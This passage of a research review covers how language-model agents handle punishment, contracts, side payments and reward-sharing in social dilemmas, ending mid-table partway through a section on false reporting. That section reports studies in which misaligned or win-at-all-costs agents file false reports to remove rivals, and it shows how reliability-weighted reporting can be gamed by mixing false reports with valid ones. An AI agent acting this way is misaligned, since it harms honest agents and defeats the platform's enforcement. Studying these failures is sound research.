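### What happens when groups can punish

Teo ran the four-player game for ten rounds, with and without a punishment stage, using six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of models that anyone can download. Agents could assign up to 10 punishment points to each of the other players. Each point cost the punisher one token and took three from the player punished. The last column of the table gives the extra punishment that went with contributing one more token. A positive number means high contributors received more punishment.

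| Model size (billions of parameters) | Last-round contribution without punishment | With punishment | Extra punishment per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.25 |

The punishment stage lowered the final contribution by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, whereas it raised people's contributions by about 12. Some of the decreases are small, and Teo gives no margins of error for them, but the contribution fell in all six cases.

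Bin Tareaf ran almost the same game with a wider set of models, including versions of Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi. The option to punish significantly lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. The largest fall was 53% of the endowment, or more than 10 tokens.

These agents were willing to punish. In the median model, at least one agent punished in 97% of runs, and agents spent a median of 2.5 points each per round on punishment. This removed another 7.5 points from the targets, for a total loss of 10 points per agent per round. Full cooperation earns each agent only 12 points more than if nobody contributed, so punishment on this scale destroys most of what the group could gain.

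Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, found a similar problem in groups that mixed four larger models, including Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. Letting the agents send each other a single word raised contributions from 48% to 71% of the endowment, but average earnings over the game fell from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. Madmoun and Lahlou attribute the drop to exploitation and punishment. Punishment is the likelier cause, because exploitation only moves tokens between players and higher contributions should have raised the average.

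With the pot's multiplier raised from 1.6 to 4, agents that could communicate contributed everything and earned slightly more than those that couldn't. But with four players, a multiplier of 4 returns every token to its contributor in full, so agents gain nothing by free riding.

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) also tested costly sanctions, as one of eight arrangements in a simulated market of 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents. The most successful was mediation, in which a neutral party carries out trades for agents that ask it to.

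### Why punishment didn't help

Punishment may not have raised the agents' contributions much partly because they were already high without it. People's contributions fall to about 3 tokens without punishment, but Teo's agents still contributed between 8 and 16 in the last round. Eight of the eleven models for which Bin Tareaf reports complete results ended at 78% of the endowment or more, and two of those contributed everything. This would not explain why punishment lowered contributions.

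Punished agents might retaliate and start a feud. Teo found almost no relation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.12. But this is weaker evidence against retaliation than it seems, because the punishment prompt that Teo prints lists only the current round's contributions. If the agents saw nothing else, they didn't know they had been punished, so they couldn't have retaliated.

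The same problem affects the main result. None of the contribution prompts that Teo prints mentions punishment, so the agents may have had to infer its existence from a drop in earnings. People in the original experiments knew about the punishment stage before they contributed.

At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more were punished clearly more, which gives everyone a reason to contribute less. The models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters showed this pattern even in the first round, before there was anything to avenge. Human antisocial punishment may look similar in the data but have a different cause.

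Bad targeting can't fully explain why contributions fell. The largest fall came in the 3-billion-parameter model, which punished high and low contributors about equally. The largest model mostly punished low contributors, and heavily enough that contributing more should have left an agent better off. If Teo measures punishment in points, contributing one more token cost an agent 0.6 tokens but spared it 0.25 points of punishment, worth 0.75 tokens. Contributions still fell slightly. The agents either didn't notice that contributing more reduced their punishment or didn't act on it.

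Teo calls the targeting results unstable because they change with model size and prompt wording. The program that read the agents' replies also recorded zero punishment for any it couldn't parse, so the true amounts may be higher.

In Bin Tareaf's experiment, the models that spent the most on punishment also had the largest falls in contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.84. Heavy punishment may have driven contributions down, or falling contributions may have given agents more to punish. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B never punished, and their contributions didn't change. But they also contributed the same fixed amount in the first and last rounds without the punishment option, so they may not have been responding to anything.

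"Punishment" is a loaded word, and a model might react to it rather than to the payoffs. Teo replaced it with "deduction", "fee" and "points" without changing the rules. "Punishment" didn't consistently lower contributions, and at some model sizes it produced the highest ones. But the 14-billion-parameter model contributed 10.70 tokens in the last round with "punishment" and 5.92 with "points", a larger difference than the punishment stage made at any model size.

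The figures in the main table come from the "deduction" wording. With "fee", the 7-billion-parameter model contributed 16.03 tokens, slightly more than it did without punishment. So the claim that punishment lowers contributions at every model size holds for the "deduction" wording but not for all four wordings.

Language models were almost certainly trained on accounts of the famous experiments, and might reproduce their results. But punishment did not raise the models' contributions, which it would have done if they were simply reproducing those results.

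Language models may have picked up human habits without the reasons behind them. Bin Tareaf tested this in the ultimatum game, where one player offers another a share of 100 points and both get nothing if the second player refuses. Refusing a low offer is a kind of costly punishment, and people often refuse offers below about a third. Bin Tareaf changed the game so that a player who refused got 40 points, and so did better by refusing any offer below 40. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, so its cut-off stayed close to the human one. Qwen3-8B accepted everything, including offers of 10. Only one of the twelve models, a small reasoning model called R1-Distill, put its cut-off in the right place.

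However, models that could name the experiments behaved no differently from those that couldn't. The text an agent has just read may matter more. Madmoun and Lahlou had agents play short games in which defecting was the rational choice, then gave them written lessons from those games before they played the public goods game with punishment. These agents earned 153.6 tokens on average, compared with 251.1 for agents that played the same games but received only neutral advice.

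### Rules that agents write for themselves

The experiments so far gave each agent a ready-made option to punish. Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, tested whether agents would make punishment part of their own rules. They used groups of six agents running GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two changes to the group's rules, and all six then voted on the proposals. In a second condition, a search program tried many sets of rules in advance and imposed the best one.

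In 30 runs, no group that wrote its own rules told its members to pay to punish each other. The search program's rules for the public goods game, however, told players to contribute all 10 tokens every round and to spend one token to punish a player who contributed less. Groups with these rules scored 0.472 on a measure that combined wealth, survival and conflict, compared with 0.376 for groups that wrote their own rules and 0.336 for groups with no rules.

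In Niranjani and colleagues' data, 29 of the 30 groups adopted penalties of some kind, such as a 5% deduction for contributing too little. This casts doubt on their conclusion that self-governing groups are reluctant to punish their own members. The groups avoided penalties that a member would have to pay to impose. The simulation never carried out the deductions, so the agents' rules depended on enforcement that no member had to pay for, which is what a second-order free rider hopes for.

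The result also has more ordinary explanations. Only 10 of the 30 runs were public goods games in which agents could pay to punish. In those games, an overseer removed the poorest player every ten rounds, so agents that spent tokens on punishment risked being removed. The search program didn't face that risk, and the instructions for judging its candidate rules included a check for strategic use of punishment.

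It isn't clear that the punishment rule helped either. The study's conflict score for this game, the share of tokens spent on punishment, was zero in every run. The agents may have contributed because of the threat, or just because they were following the first rule. Niranjani and colleagues didn't test the rules without the punishment clause.

The imposed rules also worked badly when circumstances changed. With a multiplier of 0.75, every contribution destroys value, but the agents kept contributing as instructed. They scored 0.477, while groups that wrote their own rules scored 0.536 and groups without rules 0.513.

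### Larger and newer models

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, tested six larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus. In each group of five agents, one was a manager that could spend its own tokens to punish or reward the others. Grok agents cooperated 16% of the time without a manager and 100% with one, which the researchers present as a success for enforcement.

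But the groups with managers could also talk, and talking alone raised Grok's cooperation rate from 4.5% to 95%. Grok's two starting rates, 16% and 4.5%, come from separate runs of what should be the same condition. Gemini 2.5 Flash's starting rates were 96% and 55.5%, so chance or some unreported difference had a large effect. The study also counts any contribution above zero as cooperation.

Groups that mixed different models and could always talk provide a fairer test. With an elected manager, 99–100% of choices were cooperative. Without one, cooperation was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower in the five mixtures that included Qwen Plus, but only half a point lower in the one that didn't. Enforcement apparently helped contain Qwen Plus, which tended to free ride. Managers could both reward and punish, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered.

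The most recent models in these studies are GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, which Baltaji and Varshney used in their bribery games. Claude Haiku 5.5 leaders set fines so badly that they used up some of the gains from cooperation, much as the smaller models did. But those leaders paid nothing to impose a fine, so the experiment did not test whether newer models would punish at their own expense.

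The older results may not predict how current models behave. Teo tested a single family of models with at most 32 billion parameters, and Bin Tareaf's models were all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Teo's agents generally kept contributing even when the prompt told them it was the last round, whereas larger models in another benchmark defected at that point. A model that works out its incentives more carefully might punish less, because punishing lowers its own payoff, yet respond more to the threat of punishment from others. To test this, researchers would need to run the same game on current models, with and without punishment, and make sure the agents know the rules before they contribute.

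## Can agents sustain cooperation by paying one another under contract?

A player who punishes a free rider gives up some of its own points, and many of the language models in the last section either rarely punished or punished so much that the whole group ended up worse off. Contracts avoid both problems by having the players agree in advance that certain actions will trigger payments between them. Nobody has to volunteer to punish, and the points one player loses go to another.

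### Signing a contract in the running game

The contract in the first section required a defector to pay the other player 1.5 points, which made cooperation the dominant choice. Any payment T above 1 would do the same.

The contract takes effect only if both players sign it. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyzes the decision to sign in the same game, but with 3 points subtracted from every payoff. If either player refuses, both defect and get 1 point each. If both sign, both cooperate and get 2 points each. Each player therefore prefers to sign, even if it cares only about its own points.

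The contract could instead make each player pay the other T points whenever the other cooperates. The payments between two cooperators would cancel, and a lone defector would pay T. Every payoff would be the same as before, so a sanction and a subsidy are equivalent in a two-player contract of this kind.

Contracts also sustain cooperation in larger groups. In the three-player public goods game from the first section, a player gains 0.5 points by defecting. If the contract makes a defector pay 0.6 points, split between the other two, it does better to contribute. The payments a player receives depend only on what the others do, so they don't affect its own choice.

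### Why promises alone may fail

*Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) studies whether players could do without a contract and simply promise each other payments. In its model, all players announce their promises at the same time, before they play the game. Each promise binds the player who made it, even if no other player has agreed to it.

In their main example, each of two players can contribute one unit to a public good at a cost of 5 points. The first unit is worth 4 points to each player and the second is worth 3. One player's payoffs are:

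| | Other contributes | Other doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 2 | −1 |
| Don't contribute | 4 | 0 |

Suppose players A and B in a prisoner's dilemma each promise to pay the other 2 points for contributing. Contributing is then at least as good as not contributing, whatever the other player does, so the promises seem to solve the dilemma.

But A can do better by promising something else. While B's promise stands, A could offer B 1.1 points for each contribution that *either* of them makes. The payoffs to A and B become:

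| | B contributes | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A contributes | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| A doesn't | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

A's promise to pay B if A contributes cancels more than half of what B offered A for contributing. This commits A to free riding, because A now does better by not contributing, whatever B does. B expects this and contributes anyway, because 0.1 points is better than nothing. A ends up with 2.9 points instead of 2.

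Jackson and Wilkie define a player's *solo payoff* as the most it could secure if it were the only one able to make promises. Here that is 3 points, because A can contribute nothing and pay B just over 1 point to contribute. They prove that if two players settle on definite promises and actions, each must get at least its solo payoff. Otherwise a player could promise to hand back whatever the other had offered and add the promises it would have made alone. The two players would need 6 points between them, but the game never produces more than 4. The only equilibria therefore involve choosing promises at random, and they are inefficient.

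Whether this happens in a prisoner's dilemma depends on greed and fear, the two reasons to defect from the first section. A player can defect and pay the other just enough to overcome its fear of cooperating with a defector. The defector does better this way than under mutual cooperation if greed is larger than fear. In Jackson and Wilkie's example, greed is 2 and fear is 1. In the running game both are 1, and under Jackson and Wilkie's conditions the players can barely sustain cooperation, by each promising to pay the other 1 point if it defects against a cooperator. If a lone defector got 3.1 points instead of 3, cooperation would no longer be possible.

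Promises can even make players worse off. In another of their examples, the players can get 2 points each in an equilibrium of the original game, but each could get nearly 3 by paying the other to move to a different outcome, so that efficient equilibrium doesn't survive. But in a simple coordination game with one good equilibrium and one bad one, promises eliminate the bad one.

Requiring acceptance helps because it allows payments in both directions. With a promise, A can only give points away, since it can't commit B to pay. If A wants more than an equal share, it has to get it through its moves in the game, as it did by free riding. If B has to sign, A can instead propose that both contribute and that B pays A for the deal. A then has no reason to reduce the total to increase its own share.

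Later work found other ways to make promises effective. *Alternate contracts for side payments* reports that having two players take turns making binding offers supports more efficient outcomes of a certain type than having them make offers simultaneously. In *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025), players make a series of small commitments before the game. Starting from almost any Nash equilibrium, they can reach any division of the largest possible total points that leaves everyone better off. If they can only commit to destroying their own points, they can still reach any outcome that everyone prefers to the equilibrium, but the outcome with the largest total may not be among them.

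### One agent proposes

Christoffersen and colleagues extend contracts to games with many steps, in which the agents' actions change the situation they face. One agent proposes a contract at the start, and any other agent can veto it. The contract specifies payments that always sum to zero. These depend on the situation and on everyone's actions, and they can include a payment on signing.

They prove that in every subgame perfect equilibrium of this larger game, the agents maximise their total payoff. The argument has three steps:

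1. Nobody signs a contract that leaves it worse off than refusing. The proposer can therefore get at most the largest possible total minus what the others would get without a contract.
2. Some contract gives the proposer exactly this amount. It makes any departure from the best joint plan unprofitable, and a payment on signing transfers the gain to the proposer.
3. The proposer chooses such a contract because no other contract pays it more, and the agents then follow the best joint plan.

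In the running game, the proposer could add a clause requiring the other player to pay it 1 point on signing. Both would then cooperate, and the proposer would get 3 points while the other player would get 1, the same as the other player would get without a contract. If the other player refused because it gained nothing, the proposer could ask for 0.99 points instead.

The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The agents must observe the full situation, and the contract must be able to depend on all their actions. Contracts must also allow payments of up to R/(1 − δ), where R is the largest amount an agent can gain or lose in one step. A payment of that size is enough to outweigh anything an agent could earn in the rest of the game. If the situation always reveals who departed from the plan, the contract can be much simpler because it doesn't need to list actions.

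There must also be only one proposer. If two agents can propose contracts, one may propose a contract that improves its own position in case it later rejects the other's proposal, which can reduce the total payoff.

The claim about *every* equilibrium seems to need the further assumption that each agent votes as though its own vote were decisive. In the model, all agents vote at once and a single refusal blocks the contract, so an agent that expects another to refuse loses nothing by refusing too. Without the assumption, everyone could therefore reject a contract that would benefit them all.

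### Training agents to use contracts

Reinforcement learners may not find good contracts, even when a proof shows that such contracts exist. Early in training, agents haven't yet learned how to behave under a contract, so even a good one may produce poor results. The proposer may then settle on a worse contract.

Christoffersen and colleagues' training method, MOCA, trains agents in two stages. For about the first 90% of training, it imposes contracts at random, and the agents learn how to act under each. It then freezes their behaviour in the game, and they learn only which contracts to propose and accept.

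The researchers tested groups of two, four and eight agents in five games. In one of them, Cleanup, agents earn points by eating apples, which grow only if somebody removes waste from a river. Cleaning earns nothing, so selfish agents leave it to others. Under the contract, the other agents pay an agent up to 0.2 points for each piece of waste it removes. In another game, an ambulance that loses 100 points for every step of delay can pay the cars ahead to let it through.

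Agents with contracts cooperated fully in the prisoner's dilemma at all three group sizes. In the three more complex games, MOCA did at least as well as a single controller trained to maximise the total payoff, except in a two-agent game with enough food for the agents to ignore each other. Agents that could give points away but couldn't commit to doing so did much worse in the simpler games. Standard training without the two phases was enough in some games and did better in the public goods game.

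In these experiments, the agents were choosing a payment more than designing a contract. For each game, the researchers decided which behaviour the contract would reward or penalise, and the agents picked only the amount, so the agents didn't have to discover, for example, that cleaning the river mattered.

### Learning to reward others

Agents may also learn to reward each other without a contract. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses a game called Escape Room to illustrate the difficulty of cooperating without rewards. In the two-player version, one agent can earn 10 points by leaving through a door, but only if the other pulls a lever and loses 1 point. If the first agent gave the second 2 points for pulling the lever, both would benefit.

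Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble finding this solution. It evaluates an action by the points that follow in the same episode, but the recipient of a reward may need many episodes to change its behaviour, so at first the giver only loses points.

Yang and colleagues' agents, called LIO, look one learning step ahead:

1. The agents play an episode and reward each other according to their current rules for giving rewards.
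2. Each agent updates its behaviour based on all the points it received, including those from other agents.
3. They play again with the updated behaviour.
4. Each giver estimates how a slightly larger reward would have changed the recipient's update, and how that change would have affected the giver's own points from the game. Multiplying the two gives the benefit of a larger reward.
5. The giver subtracts a cost for the rewards it hands out and adjusts its rule in the direction that increases the result.

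In the running game, the other player's cooperation is worth 2 points to the giver, whatever the giver does. If a slightly larger reward makes the other player one percentage point more likely to cooperate, the giver's expected benefit is 0.02 points. Each LIO agent makes a calculation similar to that of Baumann and colleagues' planner, but for its own benefit.

Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma if they can calculate the effects exactly. In experiments, LIO agents consistently found the best solution to Escape Room and divided the work in Cleanup almost optimally.

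An LIO agent needs a good model of how the other agents learn. It can estimate this model from what it observes, but only by assuming that the others are reinforcement learners. The researchers also choose how heavily training penalizes an agent for giving points away, so an agent doesn't necessarily treat a point given away as a full point lost. Because there is no contract, an agent can stop giving whenever its rule for giving changes.

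### How much reward agents must share

Contracts and rewards tied to particular actions require someone to decide which actions count as cooperation. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) avoid this by having players share a fixed proportion of everything they earn. They calculate the smallest proportion that makes cooperation a dominant strategy.

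In the running game, defecting gains a player 1 point and costs the other 2. If each player keeps a share s of its points and gives the rest to the other, the effect of defecting on a player's own total is

s × 1 − (1 − s) × 2.

This is negative if s is below 2/3, so each player has to give away more than a third. If they give away 40%, for example, two cooperators still get 2 points each, while a lone defector gets 1.8.

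The share of points that players must give away can rise steeply with the size of the group. Suppose a player's cooperation still produces 2 points, but these are split equally among all the other players. With n players, each can keep at most 2/(n + 1) of its points, which is 1/2 with three players and about 2% with 101. But if the players stand in a circle and each one's cooperation benefits only one neighbour, they can keep 2/3 however large the group is, because each player only has to share with the neighbour whose choice affects it.

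Sharing can also lead to disputes over fairness. Willis and colleagues take a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, then triple one player's payoffs so that it gets 9. The smallest transfers that make cooperation dominant leave both players with 6. The player who started with 9 may object, but if it kept more, it would have a reason to defect. One solution is to give the surplus to an outsider, whom they call the lawyer, who returns part of it only to players who cooperated. In their example, this produces a split of 8 and 4.

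Players may also refuse to sign. In the game of Chicken, a player who expects the other to give way has no reason to sign a sharing agreement, because it can get 4 points by defecting but only 3 under the agreement.

Who receives a reward also affects whether agents learn to cooperate. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, trained two simulated cooks who had to pass ingredients across a counter. Their bonuses came from the designer, not from each other. When only the cook who performed the rewarded step got a bonus, the pair did not learn to cooperate. They did learn when the same bonus was split equally, because the cook who supplied the ingredients then earned a share.

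### Contracts against the alternatives

Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts with three other ways of supporting cooperation among language models. Trials in 2023 and 2024 had already given language models contracts, but this study was the first to test several mechanisms on the same models and games.

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They played four social dilemmas:

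- **Prisoner's dilemma:** the running game.
- **Public goods:** three players decide whether to contribute 1 point to a pot that grows by half.
- **Traveller's dilemma:** two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2, and the other gets the lower price minus 2. Each therefore wants to undercut the other, until both charge 2.
- **Trust game:** an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, while the partner decides whether to share the returns.

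With *repetition*, the same players met again with probability 0.8 and saw what had happened in the last three rounds. With *reputation*, players changed partners each round and saw their new partner's record. One version also showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.

With *mediation*, players could let a neutral program choose their moves. For example, a mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate, but defect for a player who delegates alone. In the running game, delegating to this mediator is never worse than choosing for oneself. If the other player delegates, delegating earns 2 points and defecting earns 1. If the other player doesn't delegate, the mediator defects, which is the best response anyway.

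For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a design and then voted on all the proposals. A contract set a payment for each action and took effect only if every player signed it.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all of these mechanisms can support cooperation in equilibrium. For mediation, contracts, repetition and the fuller version of reputation, the equilibrium can be subgame perfect, though repetition and reputation require players to be patient enough. If players see only their partner's own record, or only the last few rounds, as in the experiments, the proof establishes just a Nash equilibrium, whose threats may not be credible.

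The results varied much more than we would expect from the theory. In this table, 0 is the average payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates, so the scores measure earnings rather than how often models cooperated.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | All four | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
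| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column gives the scores after 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics, starting from equal shares of the six models. Tewolde and colleagues couldn't run this calculation for reputation, because the players there don't meet in fixed match-ups.

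Selection made defection even more common without a mechanism, but almost eliminated it with repetition, mediation or contracts. This suggests that pressure to earn more points needn't undermine cooperation. However, no model learned anything during selection. Scores rose because models that handled the mechanism badly, especially GPT-4o, disappeared from the population. A new model designed to exploit the others might change the result.

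### Why the same theory gave different results

As with the folk theorems, cooperation is only one of the possible equilibria. A signed contract can remove the uncertainty about which one agents will reach by making cooperation each agent's best choice whatever the others do. The contracts that models proposed would have made cooperation the best choice, at least weakly, 94% of the time in the public goods game and 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. One good proposal was often enough, because the models tended to vote for it and sign it.

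Mediation also needs only one good proposal, but players still have to delegate to the mediator. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often did not, which explains much of the gap between mediation and contracts before selection.

Repetition and reputation require a player to predict how its actions will affect what others do later. Models other than Gemini often defected in the first round of the public goods and traveller's dilemmas, before they had any reason to retaliate. With reputation, models also cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record, which leaves a player little to gain from a good record.

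The models' behavior didn't seem to fit the folk theorems, either, which imply that a higher chance of another round should make cooperation easier. In the prisoner's dilemma with the simpler version of reputation, average payoffs fell from 1.54 to 1.41 to 1.32 points as this chance rose from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9. With repetition, changing the chance made little difference. The researchers ran each combination only three times, so small differences may be noise.

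The models did worse when they could also see the records of a partner's earlier partners, even though this information should let players distinguish a justified punishment from an unprovoked defection. Perhaps the longer history was hard to interpret. A summary, such as the labels that Kandori studied, might work better than a full record, but the experiment didn't test this.

Contracts helped less than repetition or reputation when Tewolde and colleagues tested a stag hunt, a game in which players gain nothing by defecting on a cooperator. Each player gets 5 points if both cooperate. The average score was 3.7 with no mechanism, 4.3 with contracts, 4.8 with repetition and about 4.9 with either kind of reputation. If players only need reassurance that others will cooperate, a contract may complicate an easy decision.

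### Unequal gains and the need for an enforcer

In Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem, the agent that proposes the contract takes the entire gain from cooperation. They suggest limiting the size of payments to make the split fairer, but this may prevent the agents from reaching the largest total payoff.

Tewolde and colleagues' contracts are harder to exploit in this way. They attach the same payment to an action no matter who takes it, so the payments cancel out if everyone cooperates. Still, some models did much better than others. Gemini without reasoning averaged a score of 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude averaged 0.85 points in the public goods game, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, although this figure varied a lot between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice.

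These differences can arise only when players choose different actions. The contracts can also involve large sums. One printed with the experiment's prompts pays 18 points for one action and charges 3 for the other. A model that misunderstands such a contract, or signs a bad one, could lose far more than it would by being cheated once in the original game.

In all of these studies, the contract is always enforced. Christoffersen and colleagues build the payments directly into the agents' rewards, so an agent can't break a contract. To enforce a contract, real agents would need a court, a platform that holds deposits, or a program that makes the payments automatically. Willis and colleagues also suggest that agents could act through programs that inspect each other before playing.

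Any such contract requires someone to check what the agents did or earned. If some defections go undetected, the contract needs a larger payment, just as a fine would need to be larger. Sharing all rewards avoids the need to judge actions but gives agents a reason to hide what they earn.

Players who expect to meet again can cooperate without an enforcer, as the cartels in the second section did. Repetition scored lower than contracts at first, but it was the only mechanism without an enforcer to come close to full cooperation after selection.

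## How are sanctions gamed, and which designs resist it?

Most of the sanctions described so far only work if the enforcer can find out who defected. A platform with thousands of agents can't watch all of them closely, so it may ask them to report each other. An agent can then gain an advantage over a rival by making a *false report*, which accuses the rival of breaking a rule when it hasn't. False reports require neither the grudge behind antisocial punishment nor the corrupt enforcer involved in bribery, both discussed in earlier sections.

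### Reporting a rival

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested how language-model agents use a reporting system. They built three simulated settings, each lasting up to 15 rounds:

- **Marketing:** 16 to 64 agents each advertise a product on a social network. In every round, 64 simulated users vote for their favourite post, and an agent's reward is the number of votes it gets. The rules forbid deceptive claims, among other things.
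- **Chatbots:** 16 to 64 agents meet in pairs and answer the same user request. Five simulated users vote, and the winner gets 1 point. The rules forbid harmful, deceptive and inaccurate answers.
- **Fishery:** 4 to 20 agents share a lake that starts with 3,000 fish. Each can catch up to 100 fish a round, and the stock regrows unless the agents deplete it. The rules require sustainable fishing and honest reporting of catches.

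Any agent could report any other. In the simplest version, a single report removed the accused agent, which then earned nothing for the rest of the run.

Half of the agents in each run were compliant and half were not. Ye and Steinhardt created some of the non-compliant agents by training them on bad advice and insecure code, unrelated to marketing, chatbots or fishing. The compliant agents in those runs had the same amount of training on good advice and secure code. The other non-compliant agents had no extra training but were told to win at all costs, told to win and given a hint about abusing reports, or told openly to use reports against rivals.

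A separate language model later judged whether each agent had broken the rules. A report counted as false if this judge hadn't flagged the accused agent. Its verdicts matched those of a more expensive judge for 81–89% of agents, and it tended to miss violations, so some of the "false" reports were probably accurate.

### Why false reports pay

In the marketing game, agents compete for the same 64 votes. Removing a rival frees the votes it would have won, whether or not it followed the rules. With 16 agents and every user voting, the average agent gets 4 votes, or about 4.3 after one agent is removed. The gain is small, but an agent gives up nothing by reporting, and removing a popular rival frees more votes. A chatbot likewise benefits from removing a strong competitor it might otherwise face.

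In the fishery, it matters much more which agent is removed. Under Ye and Steinhardt's formula, the stock grows by at most 225 fish a round, or about 14 for each of 16 agents. Removing an agent that catches 100 fish a round saves about seven times as many fish as removing one that catches 14. A selfish agent therefore does best by reporting the heaviest fishers, who are also the most likely to be breaking the rules.

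The agents trained on unrelated bad data behaved as this would predict. In the marketing and chatbot games, their reports were false much more often than the compliant agents' were. In the fishery, their reports were mostly accurate. Nobody had told these agents to use reports against rivals, but some wrote in their reasoning that removing competitors would help them, which no compliant agent did. Ye and Steinhardt found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with another model, GPT-OSS-120B.

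In each round after the first, Ye and Steinhardt instructed all the chatbot agents to think about their leaderboard position and whether to report their last opponent. They added this reminder because agents in early trials rarely considered reporting. It probably increased the number of reports, but it can't explain the difference between the two groups because the compliant agents saw it too.

The amount of training also affected reporting. In the marketing game, agents trained on 1,000 examples filed no reports. Between 10,000 and 20,000 examples, the agents trained on bad data filed more false reports, while the compliant agents filed more accurate reports.

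In the marketing and chatbot games, agents instructed to win at all costs made only modestly more false reports than compliant agents. They made nearly as many as the specially trained agents only when the prompt hinted at abusing reports. In the fishery, they accused others so indiscriminately that most agents were gone within three rounds.

False reporting didn't clearly change with the number of competitors. This is slightly surprising, because removing one of 63 rivals is usually worth less than removing one of 15. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that agents may report whenever it helps at all, or that current models may not be sophisticated enough to adjust to the number of rivals.

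When every report led to removal, the marketing and chatbot platforms removed compliant agents almost as fast as they removed agents trained on bad data, so enforcement became close to random.

### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt kept removal as the only penalty and changed how the platform decided whom to remove. They compared acting on every report with four alternatives.

The simplest alternative is to *check first*. A very small language model reads the accused agent's last three rounds of activity, and the platform removes the agent only if the model confirms the report. However, every report requires a check, and an agent whose false report is rejected can file another in the next round.

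The platform could also *remove false accusers*, meaning any agent whose report the checker rejects. This stops repeated abuse but is risky for honest agents. Suppose an honest agent is right in 90% of its reports, and the checker is right 90% of the time. The checker will reject 18% of the agent's reports, half because the checker is wrong and half because the agent is. The agent would have less than a 50% chance of remaining on the platform after four reports. If it cared about its own payoff, it would leave reporting to others, which is the second-order free riding described earlier.

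A milder approach is to *weight reports by reliability*. If the checker has confirmed v of an agent's reports and rejected f of them, its reliability is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

A new agent therefore starts at 2/3. When an agent reports another, the platform adds the reporter's reliability to the accused agent's suspicion score, and it runs a check once that score reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check, but an agent with a bad record has to report repeatedly or wait for others to report the same agent. After the check, the platform resets the suspicion score to zero and updates the reliability of every agent whose reports contributed to it.

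An agent can exploit this rule by mixing false reports with valid ones. Over time, its reliability approaches the share of its reports that are valid, so it can keep triggering checks by itself as long as fewer than one in three is false.

Counting each false report three times changes the formula to

(2 + v) / (3 + v + 3f),

and lowers this limit to one in seven. But an agent can still file false reports forever if it files enough valid ones. Ye and Steinhardt therefore *escalate the loss of reliability*. The first false report counts as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9, and so on, which gives

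(2 + v) / (3 + v + 3f(f + 1)/2).

The table applies the three formulas to an agent with 10 valid and 10 false reports. The last column shows how many of an agent's first 100 reports could be false without its reliability ever falling below 2/3.

| | Reliability | Reports needed to trigger a check | False reports possible in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 12/23 = 0.52 | 2 | 33 |
| False reports count three times | 12/43 = 0.28 | 3 | 14 |
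| Escalating loss | 12/178 = 0.07 | 10 | 5 |

With escalating penalties, an agent needs 6 valid reports to make up for its first false one, 12 more for the second and 18 more for the third.

However, escalation also lowers the reliability of honest reporters who make mistakes. An agent with 90 valid and 10 mistaken reports has a reliability of 0.89 with equal weights but 0.36 with escalation. If it keeps making mistakes at the same rate, its reliability falls towards zero. This hardly matters over 15 rounds, but a permanent platform might need to let old mistakes expire. An agent with a ruined record could also return under a new identity and start again with a reliability of 2/3.

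### Which design worked best

Ye and Steinhardt tested all five designs in 12 settings, combining three games with four kinds of non-compliant agents. They scored each design by how well it removed agents that had broken a rule while sparing those that hadn't. Removing agents at random would score 1, and higher scores are better.

| Non-compliant agents | Remove everyone reported | Check first | Remove false accusers | Weight by reliability | Escalate |
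|---|---|---|---|---|---|
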